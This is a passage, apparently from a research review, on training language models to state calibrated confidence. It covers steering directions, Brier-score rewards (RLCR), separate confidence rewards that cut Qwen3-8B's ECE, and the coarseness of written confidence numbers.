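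Tuning may also leave the information about uncertainty intact and change only how the model reports it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes directions in base models' internal signals that track stated confidence. Adding these directions to the tuned versions' signals raised or lowered their stated confidence in all three model families tested.

If the reward is the cause, changing it should help. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model writes a confidence next to its answer and the reward includes a Brier score for that confidence. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. In tests by Ma and colleagues, RLCR gave a much lower ECE than rewarding correctness alone, but also lower accuracy.

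Their own method applies one reward to the reasoning and another to the written confidence, which it scores partly against the share of correct answers in a group of attempts at the same problem. This training lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points, as much as with the correctness reward alone. Because the method trains the written confidence separately, the model's probabilities for the answer itself may be as extreme as before.

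Written confidence numbers are also coarse. In the life-expectancy test of Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences that chat models wrote were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that training on such numbers tends to leave only a few distinct values. It proposes computing the confidence inside the model, where the calibration loss can adjust it directly. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written numbers but also uses confidence that the model writes during its reasoning.
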